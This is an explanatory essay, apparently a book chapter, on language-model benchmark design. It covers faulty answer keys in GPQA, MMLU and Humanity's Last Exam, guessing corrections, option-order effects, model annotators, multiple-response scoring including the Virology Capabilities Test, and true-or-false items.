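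The non-experts scored 34%, according to Artificial Analysis' benchmark page, *All evaluations*. The gap between 34% and the experts' 65% is good evidence that the questions require expertise. Artificial Analysis attributes both figures to GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 questions, but the NYU post clearly gives 65% as the score on the complete set. The experts' accuracy on Diamond must have been higher, because a question could enter Diamond only if both experts got it right, or if one did and the other had made a demonstrable mistake.

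Even this procedure let mistakes through. One physics question contained a wrong formula and also described a quantum state as having Kraus operators, which belong to the processes that act on states. The first expert to check it admitted to a careless mistake, accepted the writer's answer, said it could have been found by elimination, and "liked the question a lot". The next expert spotted the faulty wording, but only after the single round of revision had ended. Despite the errors, a physicist who later contacted GPQA's makers could tell which option they intended.

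The post therefore put the share of sound questions in Diamond between 74% and 100%, with a guess near the top of that range. Model scores now support the guess. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a leaderboard since retired because models do so well, had a top score of 95.45% on 1 September 2026, or about 189 of 198 questions. No model could plausibly score that high if a quarter of the answer keys were wrong, unless the errors were predictable or the model had seen the keys in training.

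### Audits of finished tests

Most older benchmarks had no such checks, and people began looking for errors only after years of use. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts review 5,700 questions from MMLU, 100 from each of its 57 subjects. The experts looked up each question's original source where they could, and judged whether the wording and options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether that option matched the recorded answer. The labelled questions make up the MMLU-Redux dataset.

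More than 9% of these questions had an error. The estimate for the whole of MMLU, which accounts for the different sizes of its subjects, is 6.49%. Errors were heavily concentrated in certain subjects. Virology was the worst, with errors in 57 of its 100 questions. About a third of the virology questions had the wrong answer marked as correct. In one question, the answer marked as correct was to send the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola.

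Many of the faults came from copying. In some chemistry questions that ran over several lines, part of the question had become option A and the real option D had disappeared. An econometrics question contained an instruction to "consider again" an equation that was not given. Questions on professional law were based on American law but didn't say so. The 6.49% therefore includes vague and incomplete questions as well as wrong answer keys.

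Gema and colleagues checked their own audit by comparing three annotators' decisions about whether questions in five error-prone subjects had errors. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.64 in human sexuality to 1.0 in formal logic, where it is easier to prove that an answer is wrong.

Removing the faulty questions raised scores substantially. Ten leading models scored 55% to 60% on all 100 virology questions and 86% to 93% on the 43 sound ones. Gema and colleagues also stress that the rankings changed, with one Llama model rising from 16th in virology to first. The evidence for that is weaker, because the 16th place came from a longer list of models than the ten in the new ranking, and the gap between 86% and 93% is only three questions out of 43.

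HLE reviewed its questions more carefully than that, but it also filtered them in a way that tends to collect wrong answer keys. Contributors first tried each question on several leading models, and it went forward only if the models failed. A model can "fail" because the question is hard or because the recorded answer is wrong. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions, which reviewers with graduate degrees then cut down.

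Suppose, for example, that contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answer keys. The models answer 90% of the 950 questions with correct keys correctly and never match a wrong key. The filter removes the 855 questions the models answered correctly and keeps the other 95, along with all 50 that have wrong keys. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% to 34% before human review begins.

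According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the 321 chemistry and biology questions that had no images, using its own agent and independent experts. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation. Ríos also blames the filter for the errors.

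Scale AI, one of HLE's two organizers, responded with its own check, which found an error rate of 18%. The two figures differ greatly, but the checks applied different standards. Published research can be wrong or out of date, and HLE's rules allowed questions based on unpublished work, so a conflict with the literature is strong evidence, though not quite proof, that the answer key is wrong. Either figure is high for a test meant to compare models at the limit of human knowledge. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

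*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later audited all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and solution separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and another group of experts weighed the results. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. For questions that looked repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections and a final group chose between them or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain.

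Some of the 1,832 questions outside the accepted group had correct keys and a fault only in the written solution, which does not affect a model's score. The auditors were uncertain about others because they lacked the expertise or evidence to decide, and those questions may be fine.

On the text-only questions whose wording or answer changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, and on the full text-only set it rose from 33% to 43%. Other models gained similar amounts. Part of the rise might come from the method, since strong disagreement between models and the answer key helped flag questions, and models suggested some of the repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but they could have favoured answers that models already gave. The auditors also work at Alibaba, which develops some of the models tested. Even so, gains of 30 to 40 points on the corrected questions are hard to explain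 unless many of the original answers were wrong.

### What a wrong key does to a score

If 10 of the 200 refrigerator keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly gets 190 points, or 95%. No amount of food-safety knowledge will take it higher. More generally, if a share *e* of the keys is wrong, a model's expected score is

score = (1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *m*

where *a* is its accuracy on the sound items and *m* is how often it happens to choose the wrong answer that the key records. A perfect model has *a* = 1 and *m* = 0, so its score is 1 − *e*.

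The last term can reverse a ranking. Suppose all ten wrong keys come from the mistaken belief that the four-hour rule doesn't cover cooked rice. A model that makes the same error gets all ten points. If it also gets 182 of the 190 sound items right, it scores 96% and beats the perfect model. With ten wrong keys, the model that scored 85% could have a true accuracy anywhere from 80%, if it matched all ten wrong keys, to 90%, if it answered all ten items correctly and got no credit.

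The NYU post draws a practical rule from this, which is to use the share of questions on which experts agree as an estimate of the highest meaningful score. A benchmark with many faulty questions can still separate weak models from strong ones below that score. Above it, progress increasingly comes from predicting question writers' mistakes, which may be a useful skill but is different from knowing chemistry.

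Some models already seem to have matched wrong keys in MMLU. Gema and colleagues found that some did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones in professional law and formal logic. They suggest that the models may have memorized the questions and keys during training. That is plausible for formal logic, where no unstated assumption could make a wrong key right. In law, however, one of the main faults was that questions did not name the jurisdiction, and a model that assumed American law would find the keyed answer without having seen it before.

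### When competent people disagree

Some disputed questions may have no right answer. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) discuss an item about how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and doing well. The options are relieved, accomplished and proud. The answer marked correct is "accomplished", but the people who rated the options found "proud" the most plausible. The example comes from Palta and colleagues, who found that in multiple-choice questions about common sense, people rated an option marked wrong as the most plausible more than 20% of the time. A model that misses such an item may still understand people well.

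For questions governed by a rule, there is a good case for having only one key. If half the cooks in a restaurant would serve the rice after eight hours, their votes are evidence about the cooks and don't change the rule. A single key also forces the question's author to be precise. One answer that Zhai and colleagues corrected was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. The question was what share of the draft would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was "less than 1", because the two jobs use different calculations on the hardware and produce slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. An engineer measuring a real system might still defend the original answer, but adding "in theory" to the question would leave only one correct answer.

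When no rule determines the answer, an author can ask several people and record the majority's choice. This corrects many careless mistakes. Three annotators who are each right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. Voting doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share, and it can let two generalists outvote the only specialist. Recording only the majority's choice also hides whether ten people all agreed or split six to four.

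The alternative is to keep the spread of answers. Suppose ten experienced managers consider whether to open late so that the staff can check every shelf, and six would open late. The author could record "60% yes" and ask the model for a probability instead of a choice. The author could then score the answer with a penalty based on squared error, which is lowest when the model's probability matches the managers' split. Against these ten managers, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 100% has an average penalty of 0.40, while one that gives it 60% has an average penalty of 0.24. If the model instead earned 0.6 points for "yes" and 0.4 for "no", it would always do best to answer "yes", and the test would again reward only the majority view.

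This approach costs more, because measuring the spread of answers accurately takes many annotators per item. The results also depend on who is asked. Ten managers from expensive restaurants might split differently from ten who run takeaways. The approach also assumes that the disagreements are reasonable. If four of the ten managers had misread the question, a model should not get credit for predicting their answers.

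Most questions in the refrigerator test are answered by applying a written rule, so it makes sense to give each of them a single correct answer. Its author could publish the few that remain in dispute as a separate group, with a note on the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it, as Zhai and colleagues did with their 689 uncertain questions.

### Models as annotators

Checking thousands of items by hand is slow, so test makers increasingly use models for some of the labelling. The reliability of these labels depends heavily on what the model has to judge. In *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates*, Kong and Lin (2026) had GPT-4o sort prompts into nine kinds of situation, such as formal, playful or adversarial. On a sample of 306, its kappa with two human annotators was 0.82 and 0.85, compared with 0.79 between the humans. When a model judged whether characters in simulated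 conversations had achieved their social goals, the figures were only 0.48 and 0.27, compared with 0.40 between the humans. In both tasks the model agreed with people roughly as well as they agreed with each other. That is good enough for sorting prompts, but neither the model nor the humans labelled social goals reliably enough to set a standard.

Models also rate how realistic scenarios are, and their ratings may be too generous. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to write 8,356 scenarios about the risks of AI agents at work. Forty-five workers in ten occupations rated scenarios from their own jobs, with ten scenarios per occupation. Their average rating for plausibility was 4.03 out of 5, while Gemini 3 Flash's average for the whole set was 4.81. Because the averages cover different sets of scenarios, the gap is not an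 exact measure of the model's leniency.

To check the Gemini ratings, La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 370 of the same scenarios. The two models' plausibility ratings fell in the same broad band (positive, neutral or negative) 98.9% of the time. This result has the same problem as the 147 agreements out of 160. If both models rate almost everything as plausible, they will almost always agree, whether or not they can tell a plausible scenario from an implausible one. The workers' ratings are better evidence because the workers know the jobs.

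Judging an agent's behaviour is harder than judging a scenario. Jia and colleagues had pairs of people label 160 recorded runs as safe or unsafe, without seeing the GPT-5.4 judge's verdicts. The pairs agreed on 128 runs, or 80%. The judge's label matched theirs on 85% of those 128 runs and disagreed with both people on the other 19.

Finding wrong answer keys is the most valuable job a model could do here, but the early results were poor. In 2024, Gema and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus passages from Wikipedia to consult, and it caught 83% of the faulty MMLU questions. Its F1 score, which also penalizes false alarms, was only 29%, which implies that most of the questions it flagged were fine. Models' factual knowledge has improved greatly since then. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) looks instead for suspicious patterns in the probabilities that models assign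 to the options. In a sample of 373 MMLU questions, this method found between two and four of the nine that experts had marked as flawed. Nine is too few for a firm estimate, but a method that misses at least half of the known errors can't establish that a test's answer key is correct.

Simpler faults are easier to detect automatically. *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025) describes the cleanup of a Korean counterpart to MMLU. A program searched for questions whose text gave away the answer, and GPT-4o helped label unclear wording, faulty notation and missing context. Balepur and colleagues suggest giving a model one of the checklists that educators use for writing exam questions, and having people and models repair faulty questions together.

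If a model decides the keys outright, the test measures agreement with that model. If it keys an item as though chilling rice resets the four-hour limit, a better model will lose points for answering correctly. It is safer to have several models answer each item and have people review the ones where the models confidently choose a different answer from the author's key. People should also check a random sample of the items where the models and the key agree, since those will include any mistakes the models share with the author.

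## Multiple-choice questions and why evaluators use them

Suppose the refrigerator test asked what the staff should do with the rice, without offering any options. One model writes "Throw it away", another writes "Bin it", and a third writes "I wouldn't serve that after eight hours". All three are right, but a program that searches for the words "throw it away" would accept only the first. It would also wrongly accept "There's no need to throw it away".

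Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, call this the "Key Problem". People can express one idea in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognizing that two sentences mean the same thing are language models, which are what the evaluator is trying to test. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain the popular benchmarking program lm-eval, describe three ways to deal with the problem. Human experts can grade the answers, but they are slow and expensive and make mistakes. Software can compare each answer with a reference answer. Older software counts shared words and phrases. This takes little computing power, but it would give "Don't throw the rice away" a high mark. Newer software has a second model judge the answer, but such judges have their own flaws. Finally, the evaluator can limit the possible answers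 in advance, so that checking them becomes mechanical.

Multiple choice is the most common way to limit the answers. The author decides what counts as correct when writing the item, and grading it only requires comparing two letters.

### From school tests to language models

Multiple-choice questions appealed to testers from the start because they were efficient. Balepur and colleagues trace the format to the Kansas Silent Reading Test, which Frederick Kelly proposed in 1914 as a quick measure of reading comprehension. In 1917 Robert Yerkes used the format on a large scale in his intelligence tests for the US Army. People had to mark the papers by hand until Benjamin Wood and Reynold Johnson worked with IBM on automatic scoring. The format later spread to schools, university admissions and driving-permit exams.

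Researchers first tested language software on questions taken from human exams. For years their programs usually scored each option separately and chose the one with the highest score. Balepur and colleagues credit Robinson and Wingate with showing in 2023 that the question and all its options could instead go into one prompt, as on an exam paper. This soon became the standard method.

Multiple-choice questions came to make up most of some test collections. Balepur and colleagues found that they accounted for 32% of the tasks in HELM, 71% of those OpenAI reported for GPT-4, and 79% of those on the OpenLLM leaderboard. People seldom asked models for anything similar. In a collection of ChatGPT conversations from around 2023, users asked the model to evaluate or compare something in only about 7.2% of requests.

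Those figures describe the tests and users of a few years ago. They show that evaluators gave little weight to writing and explaining, which made up most of what people wanted. The scores could still be useful, because a question can test knowledge that a user needs without looking like the user's request. Balepur and colleagues themselves think the format suits testing reading comprehension and checking objective facts.

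By late 2026, the format played a smaller part in at least some developers' reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists more than 30 capability benchmarks, most of them about coding, research or professional work. Two multilingual exams, GMMLU and MILU, are still multiple-choice. So is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which Anthropic uses to test for social bias rather than capability.

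Multiple choice remains more prominent in tests of biological risk. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists a virology test in which a model selects several answers, alongside open-ended questions about laboratory protocols. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the company's first open-weight model, includes three multiple-choice tests, on molecular biology, virology and human pathogens.

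Newer biology tests often take other forms. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, a test in which a model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI checks the estimates against 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public. Bio-Probe still has fixed answers, but the model has to give a probability and can't look up the result.

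### How well the usual reasons hold up

Evaluators value multiple-choice questions because they are cheap, fast and repeatable, because results can be compared with those of human examinees, and because the score expected from random guessing is known. Each of these advantages has limits.

Grading costs almost nothing, since a computer can mark 200 multiple-choice answers in a fraction of a second. Most of the expense comes from writing and checking the questions, as it did for GPQA. Running a large set of benchmarks through a company's paid interface adds to the expense, and Biderman and colleagues point out that this burdens independent researchers most.

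Scores are highly repeatable as long as the set-up stays the same. Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*, gave three models 993 practice questions about Scrum, a method for organizing software teams. They ran every combination of model and prompt five times. The standard deviation between runs was never more than 0.6 percentage points, and the best and worst runs never differed by more than 1.6 points. If a model had an independent 92% chance of answering each question correctly, the standard deviation would be about 0.9 points. The smaller variation suggests that the models mostly missed the same questions each time.

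Different evaluators may still get different results from the same test. Biderman and colleagues cite a comparison of three programs that ran MMLU, in which the scores differed widely and even the ranking of the models changed. A model's MMLU score can also shift by several points depending on whether the evaluator averages over all questions or over the 57 subjects. Reproducing a score therefore requires the exact prompt, settings and method of averaging.

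Evaluators can easily compare models with people, because people can answer the same questions and be graded with the same key. All three models in the Scrum study scored above 85%, the pass mark of the certificate that the questions prepare people for. But an employer who trusts the certificate assumes that a person who passes also has ordinary abilities that the exam doesn't test, such as noticing that a colleague is upset, and nobody can assume that of a model. The models also had a weakness that wasn't visible in their overall scores. They scored only 50% to 62% on questions about stakeholders and customers, although there were only eight of those questions.

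The chance level is the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% on questions with four options. Evaluators use it to estimate how a model that has learned nothing relevant would score. HEART-Bench used this estimate when it removed the characters' memories and scores fell close to 25%. However, some models score much higher than chance even when they see the options without the question, because badly written options can give away the answer.

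### Reading the model's choice

The simplest way to find out which option a model chose is to let it write a reply and have a program search the reply for the letter. This lets the model reason first, as it normally would in use, but finding the letter is not always easy. When Reflection ran its biology tests, the instructions used a dollar sign to mark where the letters should go. Some models took this too literally and copied the dollar sign into their answers, which the scoring program then treated as missing. Reflection removed the sign before scoring so that models would not lose points for this.

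The other way is to look at probabilities. Before a language model writes each word or piece of a word, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. A program can compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" at the start of the reply and take the most probable letter as the answer. This needs only one step of computation per item and shows how close the other options came. But many companies don't reveal these probabilities to outside users, as Biderman and colleagues point out, so evaluators of those companies' models usually have to read the written reply.

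The two readings can differ. Suppose a model gives C a probability of 55% and A a probability of 45%. The program that compares probabilities will always record C, but if the model picks its words at random according to their probabilities, it will write A almost half the time. The readings can also differ when a model reasons before answering. It might give A the higher probability at first, then work out from the log that the rice was warm for eight hours, and write C. In that case the initial probabilities would underestimate what the model can do.

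HELM's other method presents one option at a time and compares the probabilities of whole answers, such as "Throw it away", instead of letters. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities, so the program usually adjusts for length. Wording also affects the probabilities. A model that is more likely to write "Discard it" may give "Throw it away" a low probability, even though the two answers mean the same thing.

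The choice between letters and full answers can change average accuracy by more than 35 percentage points. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on 22 models and eight benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, average accuracy was 77.8% with letters and 41.5% with full answers. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a short description, it was 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with full answers.

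Lee and colleagues suggest that each method suits a different task. A question that begins "Which of the following" may make little sense without the list, whereas language models first learn to continue text. In their experiments, showing a model up to ten solved examples reduced the gaps but often didn't close them. They tested Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral models, so the gaps may well be smaller for the strongest models of late 2026. Even so, 34% and 71% can't both be the share of everyday situations that a model understands, and a reader who sees only one of these scores can't tell how much it depends on the method.

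### The correction for guessing

Suppose now that all 200 items in the refrigerator test have four options, and that a model either knows an answer or picks an option at random. If it knows a share *k* of the answers, it will also get about a quarter of the others right by luck:

score = *k* + (1 − *k*) / 4

Replacing 4 with any number of options *m* and solving for *k* gives the standard correction for guessing:

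*k* = (score − 1/*m*) / (1 − 1/*m*)

For a score of 85%, *k* is (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 80%. The model answers 160 questions correctly without guessing and guesses on the other 40. On average, ten of those guesses are right, which brings the total to 170. Forty random guesses will usually produce between five and 15 correct answers. The formula has the same form as Cohen's kappa.

The correction never changes the ranking of models that took the same test, because it lowers every imperfect score by a fixed rule. It matters more when someone compares scores from tests with different numbers of options or estimates how much a model knows.

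Models can also have partial knowledge or misconceptions, which makes their scores harder to interpret. A model that can't decide what to do with the rice may still know that tasting it is a bad idea. If it can rule out two wrong options whenever it is unsure, it will guess correctly half the time, and a score of 85% means that it knows only 70% of the answers. A model with firm misconceptions may do worse than chance on the questions it can't answer. If it gets all of those wrong, the same score means that it knows 85% of the answers. A model that gets 170 answers right could therefore know 140, 160 or 170 of them.

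*Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses another complication: models have their own habits when a question is too hard for them, and one might tend to pick C, for example. If the test's author has spread the correct answers evenly over the four positions, the model's guesses will still be right a quarter of the time and the correction works. But if half of the correct answers are C, the model will get half of its guesses right.

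An evaluator can also change the scoring to discourage guessing. Balepur and colleagues describe negative marking, in which a wrong answer loses points and the examinee may decline to answer. With four options and a penalty of a third of a point, a random guess gains zero points on average. An examinee who can rule out one option should still guess, because the average gain is then a ninth of a point. With a penalty of three points, answering raises the expected score only if the examinee is more than 75% sure. This penalty might suit a restaurant chain that would rather have a model admit uncertainty than give bad advice about chicken, provided that the prompt explains the rule.

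Balepur and colleagues also describe asking for a confidence score for each option, or having the examinee eliminate wrong options until it is unsure. Exams for people seldom use these methods, partly because they can make students anxious, but Balepur and colleagues don't see that as a reason to avoid them when testing models.

### How many options to offer

More options make lucky guesses rarer. Random guessing scores 10% with ten options and 1% with 100. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (Lee and Son, 2026) tests models on lists of 100 Korean sentences, where they must find the one with a spelling or spacing mistake.

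Lee and Son used 30 faulty sentences and drew the correct ones at random from a large pool. To keep the labels reliable, they accepted a sentence as faulty or correct only if three spell checkers agreed. They tested lists of 4, 10, 20, 50 and 100 sentences. For each faulty sentence, they repeated the test 1,000 times at each length, with new distractors and a new order each time. The results below come from the harder of their two settings, and the corrected scores use the formula that adjusts for guessing.

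| Model | Accuracy with 4 options | Accuracy with 100 options | Corrected, 4 options | Corrected, 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 98.8% | 85.7% | 98.4% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 71.7% | 96.4% | 71.4% |
| A.X-4.0 | 89.0% | 56.6% | 85.3% | 56.2% |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 92.6% | 21.2% | 90.1% | 20.4% |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 81.2% | 14.0% | 74.9% | 13.1% |

The corrected scores all fell as the lists grew. They would have stayed the same if the models had either known the answer or guessed at random. HyperCLOVA X Think lost 70 points and went from ahead of A.X-4.0 to far behind it. Lee and Son conclude that tests with few options can make models seem more capable than they are. Their tests with extra padding text suggested that the models struggled to compare so many candidates, not merely to read a longer prompt.

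The four-option scores may be less misleading than that conclusion implies. Consider a model that always recognizes the faulty sentence but has a 1% chance of mistaking any particular correct sentence for a faulty one. It would get through a list of four without a false alarm 97% of the time, but through a list of 100 only 37% of the time. Its spelling ability is the same in both cases, but the longer list gives it more chances to make a mistake. Which score is more useful therefore depends on the job. Someone proofreading a long report has to check hundreds of sentences, while a shift manager deciding what to do with a tray of rice has only a few options.

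The method also depends on a large supply of good distractors. Any correct Korean sentence can serve as a distractor in Lee and Son's task, but nobody could write 99 plausible distractors about mishandling warm rice. Filling the list with implausible ones would lower the nominal chance level to 1% without making the item harder.

### The order of the options

Models may choose a different answer when someone rearranges the options. Lee and Son measured one form of this, a preference for sentences near the top of the list. With 100 options in the harder setting, the faulty sentence was among the first ten about 10% of the time. HyperCLOVA X Think chose one of the first ten in about 63% of its answers, EXAONE 4.0 in about 41%, and Gemini 3 Pro in about 12%.

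In the easier setting, HyperCLOVA X Think's excess shrank from 53 points to nine, and no other model's was above two. This suggests that models rely on position mainly when they can't tell the options apart. If so, the order of the options should have little effect on a strong model's score on an easy test, but it could still distort results on the hardest questions, which often separate the leading models.

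Suppose a model taking a four-option test knows 60% of the answers and picks C for the rest. It will score 70% if a quarter of the correct answers are C, but 76% if the author happened to make C the correct answer 40% of the time.

Spreading the correct answers evenly over the positions solves that problem without extra testing, but it doesn't show which correct answers depended on the order. To find out, an evaluator can present each item four times, shifting the options by one place each time so that every option appears once in every position. A model that always picks C will then get exactly one of the four versions right. The evaluator can average the four results or, more strictly, count an item as correct only if the model gets every version right. Lee, Jung and colleagues also mention taking a majority vote of the model's answers over several orders. Voting can produce a better answer,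 but the resulting score describes a model that answers each question several times, and a manager in a hurry will ask only once.

These methods multiply the number of replies needed, so the refrigerator test would take 800 instead of 200. They also don't suit every item, since options such as 2, 4, 6 and 8 hours are easier to read in their natural order. Fei and colleagues avoid the repetition by estimating each model's position preference statistically from its answers to thousands of questions. That works for a large study, but 200 items may be too few to tell whether a model prefers position C or the answers that happen to be there.

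### What a wrong choice reveals

Two models can both score 85% on the refrigerator test and make very different mistakes, because an ordinary score weights all mistakes equally. One might always try to save warm food by chilling it, while the other might throw away good Cheddar.

Fei and colleagues studied whether wrong choices contain useful information, using 189 language models and 31,554 items from 14 benchmarks. They adapted the nominal response model, a method from human testing that the statistician R. Darrell Bock introduced in 1972. In its original form, the probability that an examinee chooses a given option is proportional to

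exp(*a*θ + *c*)

where θ is the examinee's ability, *c* is the option's general appeal, and *a* describes how that appeal changes as ability rises. A correct answer should have a high *a*, because stronger examinees choose it more often. A distractor that attracts people with partial knowledge will be most popular somewhere in the middle of the ability range. In one of the science questions, for example, the correct answer is the Sun, and Saturn attracts models that know part of what they need.

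For language models, Fei and colleagues added terms for how confident each model's probabilities tend to be, which answer positions it prefers, and how it tends to answer questions far beyond its ability. The resulting method was 83.95% accurate at predicting whether a model would get an unseen item right, compared with 82.32% for the best method that used only whether answers were right or wrong. This improvement was small, but the gain in measuring ability was larger. Knowing which distractors a model preferred roughly doubled the information per item, so in principle a test could reach the same precision with about half as many questions.

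Fei and colleagues also estimated the models' abilities from incorrect responses alone. The resulting ranking was very close to the one based on all the data, with a rank correlation of 0.943 (1 would mean identical order). In another test, 41 carefully chosen items reproduced most of the ranking from the full set of 31,554.

These results might be less impressive for an evaluator choosing between two leading products, because the models tested varied so widely. Those of known size ranged from 70 million to 235 billion parameters, and release dates ran from 2019 to 2026. Almost any sensible test will put models that different in roughly the right order. Fei and colleagues also read the probabilities at the start of the reply and prevented the models from reasoning first, so their results may not apply to models that think at length before they answer. For the refrigerator test, the author's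 record of the belief behind each distractor would be a simpler guide.

### Items with several correct options

In a multiple-response item, any number of the listed statements may be true, and the examinee must select all the true ones and none of the others. Under exact-match scoring, one missed or extra statement means no credit. With four statements there are 16 possible selections, and with ten there are 1,024, so random guessing rarely works. The examinee also can't find the answer by eliminating all but one option.

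Exact-match scores can make examinees look much less knowledgeable than they are. Someone who judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, will get a four-statement item right about 66% of the time and a ten-statement item only about 35%. In the Scrum study by Vilar and colleagues, the models averaged 94.45% on items with one correct answer and 88.2% on items with several. However, the study used only 32 questions of each type, and the two groups covered different material.

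Giving credit for each statement would be less harsh than requiring an exact match, but it would turn the item into a series of true-or-false questions, each with a 50% chance level. Exact match makes more sense when a partly correct answer is useless. For example, if a manager keeps four foods after a breakdown and one of them is unsafe, customers may still get ill.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

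The Virology Capabilities Test is probably the best-known multiple-response test of dangerous knowledge. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, made it to find out how well models could help with practical laboratory problems. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that most existing tests covered textbook facts, whereas laboratory work often depends on experience that people pass on in conversation. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio left out general laboratory biology and some material it considered too hazardous.

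SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, who averaged almost six years. Sixty-eight of them together contributed more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions, and neither writers nor reviewers knew who the others were. SecureBio then removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322, of which 101 were text-only.

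For the human baseline, SecureBio gave each virologist questions in the fields they had named as their strengths, which was fairer than testing a specialist in one method on all the others. Even on these questions, the experts averaged only 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test in 2025. Those two scores cover different sets of questions, so it is better to compare o3 with each virologist on the questions that virologist answered. On that measure, o3 beat 94% of them.

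Scores have risen since then, though less than on many other benchmarks. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had previously outscored them all. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports "mixed changes" across its biology benchmarks compared with earlier models, with no distinct jump in ability.

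SecureBio released a revised version in July 2026, with 279 questions of four to ten statements each. Reflection tested 13 open-weight models on the 107 questions that don't need images. GLM-5.2 came first with 56.4%, and Reflection's own Beam scored 52%, compared with 21.1% for experts. Beam's score isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's 52.0%, which came from a different set of questions that included images.

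Exact-match scoring can turn a moderate difference in accuracy into a large one. If a typical item has seven statements and mistakes are unrelated, the virologists' score of 21% corresponds to judging about 80% of the statements correctly, and the models' 52% corresponds to about 91%. Neither assumption is exactly right, but the scores don't mean that virologists know a fifth of their subject and models know half. The models lead on either scale.

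Refusals can lower a model's score, because Reflection counts a refusal on this test as a wrong answer. SecureBio saw no refusals from GPT-5.5, but Claude Opus 4 refused to answer more than 90% of the questions on a related test about especially dangerous pathogens.

Experts miss nearly four in five questions in their own fields, which is also some reason to doubt the answer key. A few virologists agreed on each answer, and SecureBio suggests that models do well because their training data contains the views of many specialists. If so, the models would be good at predicting what a group of experts would agree on, which is useful in a laboratory as long as the group is right. SecureBio also noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key. Some may be mistakes the models share, and others may be errors by the experts. To find out which, someone would have to check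 the evidence behind each answer or, in some cases, run the experiment.

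## Questions with only two answers

A binary item has exactly two possible answers, which is the shortest list a question can offer. The refrigerator test could ask about the warm rice in three ways:

- "Chilling the rice restarts the four-hour limit. True or false?"
- "Should the staff throw the rice away? Yes or no?"
- "Which is the better choice? A: throw the rice away. B: reheat it and serve it."

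A model can pass one of these questions and fail another, even though they look interchangeable. To judge the statement, the model only needs to know the rule and could answer without reading the scenario. To decide the case, it has to apply the rule to the temperature log and determine how much risk is too much. To pick the better option, it only needs to compare the two. A model that thinks reheated rice is slightly risky but acceptable would choose A in the third question and still answer "no" to the second. If both options are bad, a model can choose the better one without noticing that neither is acceptable.

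### When a decision really has two outcomes

Before it opens, a restaurant must either throw the rice out or keep it. A yes-or-no question suits that decision, provided that the scenario gives the facts and a rule determines which answer is correct.

Yes-or-no questions work poorly for "check a fact first" scenarios. If nobody knows when the rice got warm, the right answer to "Should the staff throw the rice away?" is "it depends". If the author marks "yes" as correct because it is safer, the question tests caution rather than whether the AI would check first. The author can add a third option, such as "the record doesn't say", or ask a yes-or-no question that has a definite answer, such as "Does the log show how long the rice was warm?"

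Questions with only two answers also don't measure how serious a mistake is. The correct answer is "discard" both for chicken that was warm for four hours and ten minutes and for chicken that was warm for two days. A model loses one point for getting either wrong, although the second mistake is far more dangerous. A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. If it believes rice spoils after 20 minutes, it will still correctly answer the question about rice left out for eight hours.

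### Guessing and uneven answer keys

With two options, a model that guesses is right half the time. If a model either knows an answer or picks at random, as assumed earlier, then one that scores 85% knows (0.85 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 70%, of the answers. With four options, a model with the same score would know 80%.

The correction also doubles the sampling error. On 200 items, a score of 85% has a 95% margin of error of about five points either way, so the corrected score has a margin of about ten.

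The correction can change a comparison between formats. In the Scrum study by Vilar and colleagues, models averaged about 87.5% on true-or-false items and 94.5% on multiple-choice items with one correct answer. If the multiple-choice items had four options each, the corrected figures are 75% and 93%, and the gap grows from seven points to 18. The samples are too small to conclude much about the formats from either gap.

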